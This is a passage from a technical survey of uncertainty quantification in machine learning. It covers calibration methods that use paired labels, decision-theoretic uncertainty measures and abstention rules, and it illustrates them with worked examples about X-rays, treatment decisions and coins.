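Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to the data, which contain only labels. Checking a distribution over probabilities would require observing the probabilities themselves. They add that each input has just one true probability, so there is no spread to observe even in principle.

But a group of inputs does have a spread, as with the X-rays that a model cannot tell apart. With one doctor's verdict per scan, we can't tell whether all the scans are ambiguous or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a second, independent doctor's verdict on each scan distinguishes the two cases.

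| 1,000 scans | Both say "cast" | Doctors disagree | Both say "no cast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Half clearly need a cast, half clearly do not | 500 | 0 | 500 |

These counts give the epistemic variance directly. Let p be the true probability for a scan, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen doctor says "cast". Two doctors who judge independently both say "cast" with probability p², which averages E[p²] over the group. A single doctor says "cast" with average probability m = E[p]. Therefore

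P(both say "cast") − m² = E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p)

For the ambiguous scans this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the clear ones it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Two doctors disagree about a scan with probability 2p(1 − p), so the other part of the variance, the aleatoric variance E[p(1 − p)], is half the disagreement rate.

A thousand pairs are plenty to distinguish a variance of 0 from one of 0.25, but estimating small variances takes far more. When m is near 0.5 and the doctors disagree about half the time, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs it is 0.008. If the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01, which is barely detectable with 1,000 pairs. Measuring it to within a tenth of its value would take about 60,000 pairs.

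The identity also requires the two verdicts to be independent. If the second doctor always copied the first, they would never disagree about the ambiguous scans, and the calculation would give an epistemic variance of 0.25 instead of zero. The variance also concerns what doctors say rather than whether the patient needs a cast. If every doctor misreads a scan in the same way, p is 1 for that scan even though the patient does not need a cast.

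### Training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues built this identity into the training of a classifier. For each input, the network predicts the labels of two independent annotators at once. With ten classes it outputs a 10-by-10 table of probabilities, one for each possible pair of labels, and training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the pair as the correct answer. From the table one can calculate p(y), the probability that one annotator chooses label y, and p(y | y), the probability that the second annotator chooses y given that the first did. The estimated epistemic variance is

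V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

This is the pair identity again, since p(y) × p(y | y) is the probability that both annotators choose y. For the ambiguous X-rays, the first verdict does not help predict the second, so p(y | y) is 0.5 and V is zero. For the clear ones, the first verdict determines the second, so p(y | y) is 1 and V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at a classmate's answer, which improves the student's guess only if the student did not already know the answer.

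The argument about the two forecasters does not apply here because the expected loss on a pair depends on E[p²] as well as on m. Someone who believes the coin is fair and someone who believes it is a trick coin would now expect different losses from the same announcement.

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, over all the inputs it treats alike, its probabilities match the average true probabilities, and its variances and between-class covariances match those of the true probabilities. They prove that a model has this property exactly when its predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Techniques that improve ordinary calibration can therefore also improve the variance estimate when applied to pairs.

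Second-order calibration gives a confidence interval for the true probability. For any β between 0 and 1, at most a share β of inputs have a true probability that differs from the predicted one by

√(V/β)

or more. With V = 0.0025 and β = 0.05, this distance is 0.22, so for at least 95% of inputs with a prediction of 0.5 and that variance, the true probability lies between 0.28 and 0.72. The interval is wide because the formula assumes nothing about how the true probabilities are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, about 95% would lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The guarantee applies to the inputs as a group, so it does not give the chance that the interval is right for one particular X-ray.

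Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also give a correction that works for any model on yes/no questions. It uses two independent labels, y₁ and y₂, for the same question. If the model predicts q and the true probability is p, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages (p − q)². For example, if q is 0.5 and p is 0.8, the labels agree 68% of the time, giving a product of 0.25, and disagree 32% of the time, giving −0.25. The average is 0.09, the square of the error of 0.3.

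Held-out paired labels can therefore measure the average squared error of any probabilities, including those of a plain softmax classifier. To correct a variance estimate, Johnson and colleagues divide each product by the model's variance, which they keep above a small minimum to avoid dividing by almost zero. They then calculate an upper confidence limit for the average ratio and multiply the variances by it. The resulting intervals are valid without any assumption about the model or the true probabilities, though they will be wide if the model is poor. The method also extends to text, which "Token probabilities in language models" covers.

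### A test on photographs with many labels

The earlier comparison of m(1 − m) with the actual squared error comes from a larger test by Johnson and colleagues. The test used photographs from CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs with more than 50 human labels each. All the networks first trained on a larger set with three labels per photograph. The researchers then used half of the CIFAR-10H photographs for further training and tuning, and the other half for the test.

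The pair networks learned from two randomly chosen labels per photograph at a time, while the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples. One version of the pair network was an ordinary network, and the other was an SNGP, which uses spectral normalisation and ends in an approximate Gaussian process. In the harder version of the task, the extra classes made the labels more random, and the scrambled pixels made the networks more likely to fit the data badly.

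The table compares each method's average predicted epistemic variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over the classes. A perfect method would have the same number in both columns for each task. The naive estimate is m(1 − m).

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
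| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP, own variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's predicted variance was 0.014 on both tasks, about a quarter of its actual error on the first and a tenth on the harder one, where the error nearly tripled. The ensemble's ordinary calibration error was also the same on both tasks, so neither number reflected how much worse it fitted the harder task. This fits the criticism that an ensemble's spread does not include errors that its members share.

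The SNGP trained on pairs was almost exactly right on both tasks. Matching averages could still hide errors that cancel out, so Johnson and colleagues also sorted the predictions into 100 bins by variance and compared predicted and actual error in each bin. On the easier task, the average gap, summed over classes, was 0.009 for the SNGP trained on pairs, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.076 for the naive estimate. On the harder task, the gaps were 0.011, 0.134 and 0.521.

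Pairing did not reduce accuracy. The SNGP trained on pairs classified 94.9% of the photographs correctly, the same as the ensemble. The pair networks sometimes overfit the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a small penalty to discourage this. The test used photographs of the same kind as the training data, so it does not show whether the estimates would remain reliable on unfamiliar images.

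### More than two labels per input

Two labels per scan are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. Suppose that in one group of X-rays half the scans have a true probability of 0.3 and half have 0.7. In another group, 84% of the scans have a true probability of 0.5, 8% clearly need a cast (probability 1) and 8% clearly do not (probability 0). Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so pairs of verdicts look the same in both. Because both distributions are symmetric, even a third verdict does not distinguish them. With four verdicts per scan, the doctors are unanimous on 24.8% of the scans in the first group and 26.5% in the second. It would take nearly 3,000 scans to make that difference twice its standard error.

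Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the idea to any number of labels, k. They call a model higher-order calibrated if the distribution of probabilities it outputs matches the distribution of the true probabilities, p, among the inputs it treats alike. They approach this goal by training the model to predict the results of k independent labels for each input. If its predictions are accurate, we can recover the averages of p, p² and so on up to the kth power. Two labels are therefore enough to split the variance. Splitting the entropy takes more, because the logarithm is not a polynomial in p and we have to approximate it with higher powers.

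The distance to the full distribution shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√k. Even a model that predicts the k labels perfectly is only guaranteed to be within K/(2√k) of the true distribution, where K is the number of classes. Distance here means how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes/no question with 100 labels per input, the bound is 0.1.

The repeated labels can be used during training, as in the work on pairs, or to correct the model afterwards. To correct a model, Ahdritz and colleagues sort inputs into groups by an ordinary classifier's output and collect k labels for each input in a sample from each group. For any input, the model then outputs the collection of label frequencies found in its group. Their theorem gives a number of inputs per group sufficient to come within a distance of 0.1 with 95% certainty.

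| Classes | Labels per input | Inputs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | about 12.8 million |

These guarantees are for the worst case, and real data can need much less. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10H with 100 groups, defined by the predicted class and the level of confidence. They used 5,000 photographs for the correction and the other 5,000 for the test. The aleatoric estimate became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and using more than two brought a significant benefit. The photographs with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric mainly showed objects that people recognised easily, but from unusual angles or cropped very closely. Most of the photographs with the highest aleatoric uncertainty were of poor quality or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

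With a fixed labelling budget, researchers must choose between labelling more inputs and labelling the same inputs more often, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide the budget. Extra labels are easiest to get when a small model is learning to imitate a large one, because the large model can produce as many independent answers as the researchers want.

### Correcting the variance of an existing model

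*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of labels to correct any model that already outputs a probability and a variance, such as an ensemble. The method is a version of Platt scaling, which fits a simple function that turns a classifier's scores into better probabilities. It fits two functions of the model's outputs, one to predict the first label and the other to predict the product of the two labels. The first estimates E[p] and the second E[p²], so subtracting the square of the first from the second gives a corrected variance.

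The method assumes a yes/no outcome and two independent labels for every input in the calibration set, but it assumes nothing about how the true probabilities depend on the input. It also requires adding a little random noise to the model's outputs. Without this or a similar restriction, the worst-case error in measuring calibration may not shrink however much data one collects. With the noise, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs of labels, and Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The guarantee covers the model with noisy outputs, so one has to use that version.

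In a simulated task, 20 networks were each trained on the same 24 examples. The variance of this ensemble had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance. A correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74.

They also used a public dataset in which 20 workers had judged the sentiment of each of 300 items about the weather. The task was to find the items on which two new workers would disagree. Auditing the top 5% of items after the correction found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items, compared with 30.9 after correcting only the probability and 49.8 when ranking by the true probabilities. The researchers had constructed the model's scores so that neither the probability nor the variance was informative by itself, so the test shows that the correction can matter but not how often it will.

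### Outcomes that happen only once

A patient's cancer outcome can be observed only once. Two doctors can give opinions about the patient's risk, but those are labels for a different question. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle such cases and that this limit comes from the problem itself. The correction by Ciosek and colleagues has the same limit because it needs two labels per input.

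Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test that needs only one. It collects all the inputs for which an ensemble's members give the same set of probabilities, and compares these with the share f of positive outcomes. An ensemble is epistemically calibrated, in Hoarau's sense, if the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and f equals the variance among the members. If the members have mean m and variance v, however, the average squared distance is

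(f − m)² + v

Setting this equal to v leaves f = m, as Hoarau also proves. The variance cancels, so the test checks only the mean. In the previous section, the members of one ensemble all give 0.6, and the members of the other give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If 60% of the outcomes are positive, both ensembles pass, with variances of 0 and 0.08. If both make predictions for the same photographs, at most one variance can be right.

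The test is still stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose that among the inputs with an average probability of 0.6, 70% are positive when the members agree and 50% when they disagree, and both cases are equally common. These predictions would pass an ordinary calibration test, because 60% of the inputs are positive overall, but they would fail Hoarau's test.

It assumes that the outcome is yes/no and that the frequency of positive outcomes changes smoothly with the members' predictions. It also needs enough data to fill bins in a space with one dimension per member. In a simulation with 10,000 test cases, about 200 bins worked best. On CIFAR-10 photographs, dropout did well on the test and random forests did badly. The variance cancels, so dropout's good result does not answer the objection that its variance ignores the amount of data.

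With one outcome per patient, we can at least find a range for the epistemic variance. If 60% of the patients with a certain score develop cancer, the variance is at most 0.24, as before. If a genetic marker splits them into two equal groups with cancer rates of 80% and 40%, the grouping-loss method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues gives a lower limit of 0.04.

The lower limit comes from applying the pair identity with a similar patient's label in place of the second label. Two randomly chosen patients from the same marker group both develop cancer with probability 0.64 or 0.16, depending on the group, for an average of 0.40. Subtracting 0.36 gives a lower limit of 0.04. The true value may be higher because patients with the same marker can still have different risks, and matching patients on more characteristics can raise the limit. Lowering the upper limit requires a further assumption, because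 one observed outcome per patient can't rule out that each outcome was already determined.

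## Decisions for which a calibrated probability is enough

A doctor who sees each patient's outcome only once can find a range for the epistemic variance but not its value. For many decisions this does not matter, because the best choice depends only on the average probability.

### One choice judged by its expected value

Suppose that a treatment gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, and that withholding it gains and loses nothing. If the probability of success is p, the expected value of treating is

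p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The treatment is therefore worth giving when p is above 0.75. At 0.8, its expected value is +0.2.

In one clinic, the doctor knows from the records of thousands of similar patients that p is very close to 0.8. In another, where the treatment is new, the doctor thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0. The epistemic variance is about zero in the first clinic and 0.04 in the second. Treating has an expected value of −0.6 if p is 0.6 and +1 if p is 1.0. The average is +0.2, the same as in the first clinic, so both doctors should treat.

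The two clinics agree because 4p − 3 is linear in p. The expected utility of any action is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging it over the plausible values of p gives the same result as using their mean, m. The epistemic variance also depends on the average of p², which the calculation doesn't use.

For a single patient, treating is the same gamble in both clinics, with a 0.8 chance of gaining 1 and a 0.2 chance of losing 3, though a cautious doctor might still prefer the first clinic's firm 0.8. A rule that depends only on the chances of each result therefore gives the same decision in both, even if it is risk-averse. For example, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes an agent that judges an action by its value-at-risk, the largest utility that the agent will get with at least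 some chosen probability. If that probability is 90%, the value-at-risk of treating is −3 in both clinics, and the agent withholds the treatment. If it is 75%, the value-at-risk is +1 in both, and the agent treats.

Simeone also states the argument for ordinary expected utility in a general form. An agent sees an observation, such as a scan, but not the state that determines the result, such as whether a bone is broken. The agent's average utility over all scans is a sum with one term per scan, so it can choose the best action for each scan separately. Each term depends on the scan only through the posterior, the probability of each state given that scan. An agent that knows the posterior can therefore choose equally well without the scan.

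Real agents have to learn these probabilities from data. In Simeone's Bayesian version, the agent replaces the posterior with the averaged probability and acts on it in the same way.

### What calibration guarantees on average

An agent may have no posterior, only a classifier that someone else trained. Simeone proves that if the classifier is calibrated, treating its probabilities as the true ones is the best policy among those that use only its output. He credits the result to a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. Calibration here has to hold for the whole list of class probabilities, not only for the confidence.

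The proof groups cases that receive the same prediction. Within each group, calibration means that each state occurs as often as predicted. The expected utility that the agent calculates for an action therefore equals the action's average utility in that group, so the action with the highest calculated utility also has the highest average utility. For example, among 100 patients with a calibrated probability of 0.8, 80 gain 1 and 20 lose 3. The total is +20, or +0.2 per patient, as the doctor calculated. The total is the same if half of the patients have a true probability of 0.6 and the other half 1.0.

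In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) reaches a similar result without assuming that true probabilities exist. In one example, a person loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by leaving it at home on a rainy one, so carrying it is better when the forecast chance of rain is above 0.25.

Suppose a calibrated forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.1 on 60 of 100 days and at 0.5 on the other 40, so it rains on 6 of the 60 days and 20 of the 40.

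| Policy | Dry days with the umbrella | Rainy days without it | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | 74 | 0 | −74 |
| Never carry it | 0 | 26 | −78 |
| Carry it when the forecast is above 0.25 | 20 | 6 | −38 |

The person can calculate the −38 in advance from the forecasts alone, because the expected loss is 0.3 on each of the 60 days and 0.5 on each of the 40, which adds up to 38.

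With the earlier forecaster who announces the long-run frequency every day, here 26%, the person would always carry the umbrella and correctly expect a total of −74. Calibration therefore makes the estimate of the result reliable but doesn't ensure a good result, as Simeone also points out. Calibration also guarantees little about single cases. If half of the patients at 0.8 have a true probability of 0.6, treating each of them has an expected value of −0.6, and the doctor doesn't know which patients they are.

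How much calibration a forecast needs depends on who uses it. For the umbrella decision, it is enough if the number of rainy days matches the sum of the forecasts on the days above 0.25 and, separately, on the days below it. A forecast used by many people with different thresholds has to be calibrated at every value. If umbrellas are less useful in wind, the match also has to hold separately for windy and calm days. Höltgen notes that comparing every possible sequence of choices in this way would require perfect yes/no predictions.

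Höltgen argues that, of two predictors that separate the cases equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. If a network ranks patients correctly but gives a probability of 0.8 to a group with a success rate of 0.7, a doctor who trusts it loses 0.2 per patient on average by treating them. Höltgen is responding to a 2025 paper by Perdomo and Recht, which argues that calibration is useful mainly because it gives everyone the same way of reading a forecast.

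### Uncertainty as the least expected loss

Starting from decisions also leads to a definition of uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider someone who has beliefs about an unknown z, must choose an action a, and suffers a loss ℓ(a, z). They define the person's uncertainty as the smallest expected loss that any action can achieve:

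uncertainty = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

The idea has been traced to work by DeGroot in 1962 and Dawid in 1998. The loss-based measures of total uncertainty described earlier are the special case in which the action is to announce a forecast.

If the action is to name a class and every mistake has a loss of 1, naming the most probable class gives the smallest expected loss, which is one minus the confidence. *ECUAS_n* (2026) derives the same result and adds that this uncertainty is largest, at 1 − 1/K for K classes, when all classes are equally probable. Softmax confidence is thus an exact measure of uncertainty when the task is to name a class and all mistakes are equally bad, as long as the probabilities are right.

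Squared error and logarithmic loss give the variance and the entropy as measures of uncertainty, but the treatment decision gives a different measure. Compared with knowing the outcome in advance, treating a patient for whom the treatment fails has a loss of 3, and withholding it from a patient for whom it would succeed has a loss of 1. If p is the probability that the treatment succeeds, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) for treating and p for withholding. The uncertainty is the smaller of the two.

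| Probability of success | One minus confidence | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Treatment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

A prediction of 0.5 is the most uncertain by confidence, variance and entropy. For the treatment decision, uncertainty is greatest at 0.75, where the doctor has no reason to prefer either choice, and is higher at 0.8 than at 0.5. A hospital that sent its least confident predictions to a specialist would therefore review the patients at 0.5 before those at 0.8, which is the wrong order for this decision. The hospital can correct the order without new information about the patients, because every figure in the table is calculated from the averaged probability and the costs.

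Conversely, *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that a researcher who picks an uncertainty measure directly has implicitly picked a set of decisions that it suits. A critic who argues for entropy over confidence, or for variance over entropy, may have a different decision in mind.

These expected losses are calculated from the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If a network gives a 0.98 probability of success to patients of whom only 70% recover, the doctor would calculate an expected loss of 0.06 from treating each patient, but the actual average loss would be 0.9. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore warn that people cannot reliably judge whether to trust a model from its uncertainty alone, and have to check the model against outside data.

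### Abstaining below a threshold

A classifier can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Abstaining is another action with its own loss, so the same argument applies. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. The expected loss of answering is one minus the confidence, so the classifier should answer when its confidence is above 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on rejection in character recognition in the 1950s.

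With c = 0.2, the classifier answers when its confidence is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above the threshold. A probability can therefore be somewhat wrong without changing the decision.

Many systems have a fixed limit on how many cases they can reject, rather than a known penalty for each rejection. For example, a clinic may have time to review only one scan in ten. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) describes this version, which minimises errors among the accepted cases while limiting the share of rejected ones. The simplest method rejects the cases with the lowest confidence. Even badly calibrated confidences can work well for this, because they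 only need to rank the cases correctly.

Here, a system should reject the cases it is most likely to get wrong, rather than those with the highest epistemic variance. Suppose the probability for one scan is known to be 0.5, and the probability for another is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. The first has no epistemic variance, but any answer is wrong half the time. The second has an epistemic variance of 0.01 and an error rate of 10%. A system that can reject only one of them should reject the first.

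Entropy can also rank predictions in the wrong order. A prediction of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a prediction of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 has an entropy of 1.28 bits. Rejecting the prediction with higher entropy would remove the second, although the first is more likely to be wrong. More generally, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* argues, with a proof and experiments, that cases should be rejected based on their total uncertainty under the same loss used to evaluate the accepted ones. When the loss counts errors, that uncertainty is one minus the largest averaged probability.

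### How well confidence detects errors

The theory assumes correct probabilities, so it does not show how well a real network's confidence identifies its mistakes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested this with confidence scores from four research fields that had rarely compared their methods. They used photographs, tissue slides and camera-trap pictures. Some resembled the training data, and others differed from it, such as blurred images or images of classes absent from training.

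They judged each score by the error rate among the accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. The table gives some of their results for convolutional networks as percentages, where lower is better. Plain confidence comes from one run of the network. Averaged confidence and mutual information, which estimates the epistemic part of the entropy, both come from 50 runs with random dropout. In the rows with new classes, every accepted image of a new class counts as an error.

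| Test images | Plain confidence | Averaged confidence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, familiar | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Camera traps, new classes | 21.7 | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 32.1 | 31.8 | 30.2 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 14.3 | 15.1 | 16.4 |

Averaged confidence beat mutual information in every row except TinyImageNet, whose pictures are unlike those in CIFAR-100. It also usually beat plain confidence, but did worse on the shifted tissue slides. Part of the gap between the first two columns comes from accuracy, because averaging the runs also changes which answers are wrong.

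In the study, no published method beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of changes. Confidence, plain or averaged, was best or close to best on every test except those with new classes. Three methods built to detect errors struggled to outperform it even on the kinds of data they were proposed for. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did best when the new classes came from a very different collection, but mostly lost that advantage when the new classes resembled the old ones.

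Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had put confidence at a disadvantage in many comparisons. In 32-bit numbers, a probability of 0.999999999 is rounded to 1, so a very confident network gives many predictions the same score. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of the predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC, here the chance that a correct prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one, from 86% to 95%. Temperature scaling also reduces the problem.

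Newer comparisons mostly agree. In the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a single network was highly competitive at deciding when to abstain, but not at detecting very unfamiliar images. The methods that were better at abstaining used ensembles, and evidential networks did consistently worse than the single network.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared confidence with 18 other scores on images that were corrupted, drawn in unusual styles or naturally hard to classify. On three ImageNet networks for which they give full results, confidence had average AUROCs of 85.4%, 85.3% and 83.2%. Only one of the 18 other scores beat it on any of the three, by 0.02 points. The Mahalanobis distance scored 42% on a vision transformer, worse than chance.

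But a network's features contain information about its errors that confidence misses. Shin and Kim point out that confidence is a single number, so near any given input it responds to movement in only one direction of the feature space. In a network with 768 features, movement in the other 767 directions leaves it unchanged, at least for small movements. To use some of the information that confidence misses, they remove the 512 directions along which the training features vary most. In the remaining directions, they measure how far an image's features lie from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and they combine this distance with the confidence.

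The combined score matched or beat plain confidence on 382 of 385 tests across five networks. The average gain on the three networks above was between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and was largest where plain confidence performed worst. These gains are real but small for a user who only needs to detect errors. The method cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class.

### The conditions behind the argument

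The first clinic and the second have the same averaged probability, but a plug-in probability can be far from it. In the earlier example of a network with a logit of 4, the plug-in probability was 0.98 and the averaged probability about 0.74. The treatment has an expected value of +0.92 under the plug-in probability, so the doctor should treat, but −0.04 under the averaged probability, so the doctor should withhold treatment. Critics are right that the plug-in probability ignores uncertainty that matters even for a single decision. Averaging accounts for that uncertainty, so the decision doesn't need a separate variance.

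Simeone's result holds for any calibrated predictor, so a single network recalibrated on labelled data also supports good decisions on average, for cases like those in that data. The averaged probability is most useful when there are no such labels, but Simeone's guarantee for it then depends on the assumed model and prior being right.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated for the cases being decided. Calibration on past cases is good evidence of this if the new cases come from the same population. Suppose a network's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a population. By a bound that Höltgen uses, at most about 11% of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. No such bound applies when the population changes. Even when the population stays the same, Chow's rule does poorly if the estimated probabilities have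 large errors, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), which cites a proposal by Fumera and colleagues to use a separate threshold for each class.

A threshold on confidence can fail when inputs come from new classes. Suppose a network knows only cats and dogs, and its probabilities are exactly right when every image shows one or the other. An image that is a rabbit with probability 0.9 and a cat with probability 0.1 gets a confidence of 1, because cat is the only known class it could be. An image that is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4 gets a confidence of 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 accepts the first image, which is probably a rabbit, and rejects the second, which is probably a cat.

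Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for any threshold, the confidence rule disagrees with the best rule under some true probabilities. The best rule adds a second term to one minus the confidence, the ratio of how common the input is among unfamiliar cases to how common it is among familiar ones. They estimate this ratio with a separate familiarity score, so confidence is still part of the rule but is not enough on its own.

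The linearity argument also assumes that the agent averages over the plausible probabilities. Simeone describes an agent that instead wants a guarantee, so it picks the action whose worst expected value across a set of plausible probabilities is highest. Suppose that the treatment succeeded in 80 of 100 similar patients. A set wide enough to contain the true probability with 95% certainty extends about 0.15 on either side of 0.8. At 0.65, treating has an expected value of −0.4, so this agent withholds the treatment. At the same success rate, it would need results from almost 900 patients before treating anyone. Unlike an agent that maximises expected utility, this one needs to know how much evidence supports the 0.8.

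The argument applies to one decision at a time. If each clinic treats 100 patients, the expected total is +20 in both. In the first clinic, the total will usually fall within about 16 of +20. In the second, all the patients share the same unknown success rate, so the total will be either near −60 or exactly +100. This difference would matter to a clinic that could not survive a loss of 60.

Finally, a calibrated probability is enough only if the decision-maker can't learn more before choosing. If the second clinic can order a test, or treat a few patients and watch the results before deciding about the rest, what it should do first depends on whether the probability is known to be 0.8 or is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0.

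## Decisions that also need the variance

A calibrated probability is enough for a doctor who decides once and can't learn anything beforehand. Doctors at two clinics with the same 0.8 chance of success may need to act differently if they can learn something first or have many patients to treat.

### What a test is worth

The first clinic knows that the chance of success, p, is 0.8, while the second thinks it is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0. The expected value of treating is 4p − 3, which comes to 0.2 at both clinics. Suppose a laboratory could tell the second clinic which of its two values is right. The doctor would treat if p is 1.0, gaining 1, and withhold treatment if p is 0.6, getting 0 instead of −0.6. The average is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for treating without the answer, so the answer is worth 0.3 to the second clinic. It is worth nothing to the first, which already knows p.

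The 0.3 is the value of information. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, define it as the expected loss of an ideally rational decision-maker who lacks a signal, minus the expected loss of one who has it. For this treatment it is

value of learning p = E[max(4p − 3, 0)] − max(4m − 3, 0)

where m is the mean of p. The second term depends only on the mean, but the first depends on how the plausible values of p are spread.

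| Plausible values of p | Epistemic variance | Expected value without learning p | Expected value after learning p | Value of learning p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.76 or 0.84 | 0.0016 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 or 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If p is either 0.76 or 0.84, the variance is positive, but the doctor would treat in both cases, so learning p would not change the decision. Learning p helps only if its plausible values lie on both sides of the treatment threshold, here 0.75, which is impossible when the variance is zero.

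Even the first clinic would benefit from a different kind of test, such as a blood marker that showed in advance which patients would respond. The doctor would treat only those 80%, for an average gain of 0.8 per patient instead of 0.2. The marker is a new feature, and it removes uncertainty that was aleatoric without it. Heiss and colleagues suggest using the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose what to pay for. If most of the total is epistemic, they suggest labelling more cases. If most of it is aleatoric, they suggest measuring more features per case, provided that there are promising ones. This advice requires an accurate split. An error that all the members of an ensemble share looks aleatoric, so a team relying on the ensemble might pay for new features when more labels would have solved the problem.

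### Choices that repeat

The doctor in the second clinic can also learn from the patients. If p is 1.0 the treatment never fails, so a single failure proves that p is 0.6. Suppose the doctor treats 100 patients one at a time and stops at the first failure. If p is 1.0, the total is +100. If p is 0.6, there are on average 1.5 successes before the failure, so the average total is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. The expected total is about +49, compared with +20 for treating everyone at once. In the first clinic the doctor learns nothing from a failure, and the expected total is +20 in any order.

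The doctor in that example would have treated the first patient anyway. If p is instead equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.0, its mean is 0.7, which is below the threshold, so a doctor who considers each patient separately never treats anyone and never learns p. Treating the first patient has an expected value of −0.2, but treating until the first failure again has an expected total of about +49. If the doctor knew that p was exactly 0.7, the best policy would be never to treat, so a doctor who has only the mean can't tell which policy is right.

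The three coins from the earlier section, each with a 0.5 probability of heads, show the same effect. One player calls ten tosses in a row and sees each result before the next call. Another player bets one unit on heads ten times at even odds.

| Coin | Epistemic variance | Chance that two tosses are both heads | Expected correct calls out of ten | Standard deviation of ten bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
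| Fair | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Unknown bias | 0.083 | 0.33 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Trick coin | 0.25 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 10 |

With the trick coin, the first call is a guess and the other nine are certain to be right. With the coin of unknown bias, the player calls whichever side has come up more often, and does better as the tosses accumulate. The bets have an expected total of zero for every coin, but the variance of the total for N bets is

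N + 4N(N − 1) × Var(p)

For a fair coin only the first term remains, and wins and losses partly cancel. With the trick coin, a gambler wins every bet or loses every bet. A gambler with five units is unlikely to lose them all in ten bets on the fair coin, but has an even chance of losing them all on the trick coin.

### Predicting several outcomes together

Both players need to know how outcomes are related, so they need a joint prediction, which gives the probability of several outcomes together. A marginal prediction gives only the probability of a single outcome. The chance of two heads is m² + Var(p), as in the identity for pairs of labels, so the joint prediction includes the variance that the marginal prediction omits.

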